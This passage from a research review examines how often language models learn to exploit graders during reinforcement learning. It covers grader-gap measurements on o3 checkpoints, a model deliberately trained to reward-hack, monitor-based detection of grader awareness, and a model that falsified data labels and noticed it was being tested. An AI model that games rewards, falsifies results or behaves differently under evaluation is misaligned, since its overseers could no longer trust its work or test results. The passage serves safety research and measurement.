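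$$\text{share of comprehensions in copy 1} - \text{share in copy 2}.$$

If the copies use comprehensions in 70% and 30% of cases, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership's preference would have a negative gap. Because the grader and the leadership have opposite preferences, the gap can't result merely from an assumption that everyone shares the grader's.

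Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across three features of coding style, the grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. Gaps between other authorities, such as the user and the leadership, stayed near zero, so the later checkpoints weren't just absorbing the documents more readily. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. One test of honesty gave it a task it could complete only by breaking a promise not to use a certain tool.

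To check the method, they tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to exploit rewards. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5 changed far less, consistent with Redwood's view that this model had learned to exploit rewards less thoroughly.

This is rare evidence from inside a large run, and it matches the direction *Physics of RL* predicts. But all the o3 checkpoints come from one run, so they count as one seed, and nobody varied the range of environments. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, which lists the group's work, summarizes the finding as "production reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking", which is broader than one run can support. The grader gap also doesn't measure how often a model exploits. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model can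 exploit out of habit, for example by always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without considering the grader.

### What companies have disclosed about production training

Companies have published enough to show that exploits occur in production training, but not how often training reaches them. In the best-documented case, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a selection of real production coding environments until it learned to exploit them. They had first told the model about exploits, through synthetic documents or the prompt. The result shows that some production environments have flaws that a model given this information learns to use, but it doesn't measure how often training would reach exploits across all production environments without it.

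Deng and colleagues cite an August 2026 statement by Anthropic reporting that exploits and loopholes had begun to outpace efforts to filter or fix them. This suggests that there were many flaws, but the statement doesn't give a number. It also means that the environments change during a run. If a company repairs an environment as soon as exploits start to rise, a low final exploit rate reflects the repairs as well as how hard the exploit is to reach.

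The closest figure to a frequency comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which Højmark and colleagues cite. A monitor that reads the model's internal activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. A model can be aware of a grader without exploiting it, and even the estimated share of aware episodes depends on the monitor's errors. If the monitor caught 80% of aware episodes and falsely flagged 3% of the rest, the true share would be 2.6%. If it falsely flagged only 1%, the true share would be 5.1%. The system card for a later model, Fable 5, reports that the model increasingly tracked whether an environment could be exploited for reward, and that this could affect its behaviour.

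Tests of finished models can't replace measurements made during training. In Apollo Research's pre-release tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test, and Apollo Research concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

To estimate reach rates from outside, researchers would need these figures from a company:

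- the number of training steps, rollouts per step and rollouts per prompt
- the number of environments, and how rollouts were distributed among them
- the starting propensity of each known type of exploit, with the number of rollouts sampled to estimate it
- how often the scorer rewarded each type, and how often honest attempts succeeded in the same environments
- the exploit rate over the course of training, with the date of every repair, filter or penalty
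- the detector's miss and false-alarm rates
- the number of runs and restarts, including any that the company abandoned because of exploits

The last figure matters because a company that stops exploiting runs and publishes only the one it kept would make exploits look rare.

A company could learn a good deal by planting harmless flaws in its training environments, and it wouldn't have to reveal those environments. For example, it might add a hidden bonus for particular words in some writing tasks, as Prime Intellect did with a small model. It would measure each word's starting propensity, use small runs to predict the onset step, and publish the prediction alongside the result. A few dozen words with different starting propensities would provide many comparisons within a single run, although the comparisons wouldn't be independent because they would all involve the same weights. These bonuses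 would test only simple exploits, but at a scale that outside researchers can't afford.
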